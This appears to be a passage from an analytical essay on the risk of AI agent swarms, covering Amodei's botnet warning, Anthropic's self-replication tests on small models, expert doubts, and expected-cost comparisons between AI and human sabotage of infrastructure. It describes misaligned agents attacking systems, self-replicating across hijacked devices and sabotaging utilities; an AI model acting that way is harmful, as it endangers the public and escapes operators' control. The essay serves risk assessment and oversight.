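In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave the most specific warning from the head of a major AI company. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (by some time between March and September 2027), such a swarm could hold the whole internet in a botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

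Amodei's forecast is about ability. In the formula, he expects the third and fourth terms to grow and assumes that the second stays where it was in July. That assumption is open to doubt because, as *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) points out, OpenAI had switched off its safety filters for the test. An agent in a finished product may be much less inclined to attack anything.

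Many security experts also doubted that an AI could take over the internet. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet has no central switch and runs on equipment from many manufacturers. "That diversity is a defense," he said. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and said such scenarios leave out the steps between concept and reality.

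The need for computing power is another obstacle. An ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices at little cost, but an AI swarm also needs somewhere to run its models. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that a company can watch its own models and cut them off, while attackers using freely available models must pay for the computing. John Thickstun of Cornell said in Boston 25 News that very few facilities in the world could host the most capable models.

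Anthropic answered this objection in October. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that the company tested models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which is small compared with the leading models. The tested models could do many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves to new machines and spread across a simplified test network, but they struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic suggested that such models could combine the computing power of many cheap hijacked devices. It said small models could become able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

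That weakens Thickstun's objection but doesn't remove it, since a model small enough to run on hijacked televisions may not be capable enough to beat professional defenders. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the post. Uuk and colleagues had found only two studies of autonomous replication in systems up to mid-2025, and their findings conflicted. The fairest summary of the evidence seems to come from Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who told Global News that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

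The argument about taking over the *entire* internet may also be a distraction. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that he worried most about "some industrial disaster" caused by an out-of-control AI. Someone who rejects Amodei's scenario can still worry about Vardi's, because a smaller disaster requires fewer things to go wrong.

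A rough calculation shows how likely the botnet would have to be for its average yearly cost to match that of human crime. Suppose the botnet would cause $300 billion in damage, as one reading of "hundreds of billions", and human attackers carry out one $10 billion attack like NotPetya every ten years. Those human attacks cost an average of $1 billion a year, which the botnet would match at a yearly chance of about 1 in 300. To match the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2024, it would need a yearly chance of about 5.5 per cent. Someone could reasonably put the true chance above both thresholds or below both, and the evidence so far doesn't rule out either view.

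### Why neither danger cancels the other

People attack infrastructure far more often than AI agents do. But how often a group offends is different from how likely each member is to offend, so the higher human total doesn't mean that AI matters less.

A year without sabotage by a small number of AI agents does not show that they are safer than human operators. Suppose 10,000 human operators commit one act of sabotage a year, and 20 AI agents commit none. If each agent had an independent 1 in 100 chance of committing sabotage that year, 100 times the human rate, there would still be an 82 per cent chance that none of the 20 did. A utility that replaced 10,000 human operators with the same number of such agents should expect 100 acts of sabotage a year.

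Severity alone can't settle how the AI risk compares with human crime. An AI disaster could be worse than anything a human criminal has done, but a $300 billion disaster with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance has an expected cost of $30 million a year, far less than the cost of one NotPetya attack every decade. If severity alone decided spending, the worst disaster anyone could imagine would always take priority, however unlikely it was. Society can reasonably pay more than the expected cost to avoid a loss it might never recover from, but it still needs some idea of the odds.

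Expected harms add up, so a smaller risk still matters beside a larger one. Precautions are best compared by how much harm each prevents for its price. In the example with 10,000 operators and 1,000 agents, a measure that prevented a fifth of human sabotage would save $200,000 a year. A measure that prevented nine-tenths of the agents' sabotage would save between $9,000 and $9 million a year. If both cost $100,000, the first is clearly worth buying, while the second might be a waste of money or a far better purchase than the first. Paying to narrow that range, by testing the agents and checking their real work, may be worth more than either measure.

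An operator can also reduce the other terms without knowing the second. Lemieux and Abouzeid draw on routine activity theory, which takes the supply of likely offenders as given and explains crime by the targets within reach and the lack of capable guardians. The theory suits AI agents well because their inclinations are so hard to measure. A water utility can also choose how many of its agents hold an operator's login, which gives it more control than it has over the number of hostile hackers in the world.
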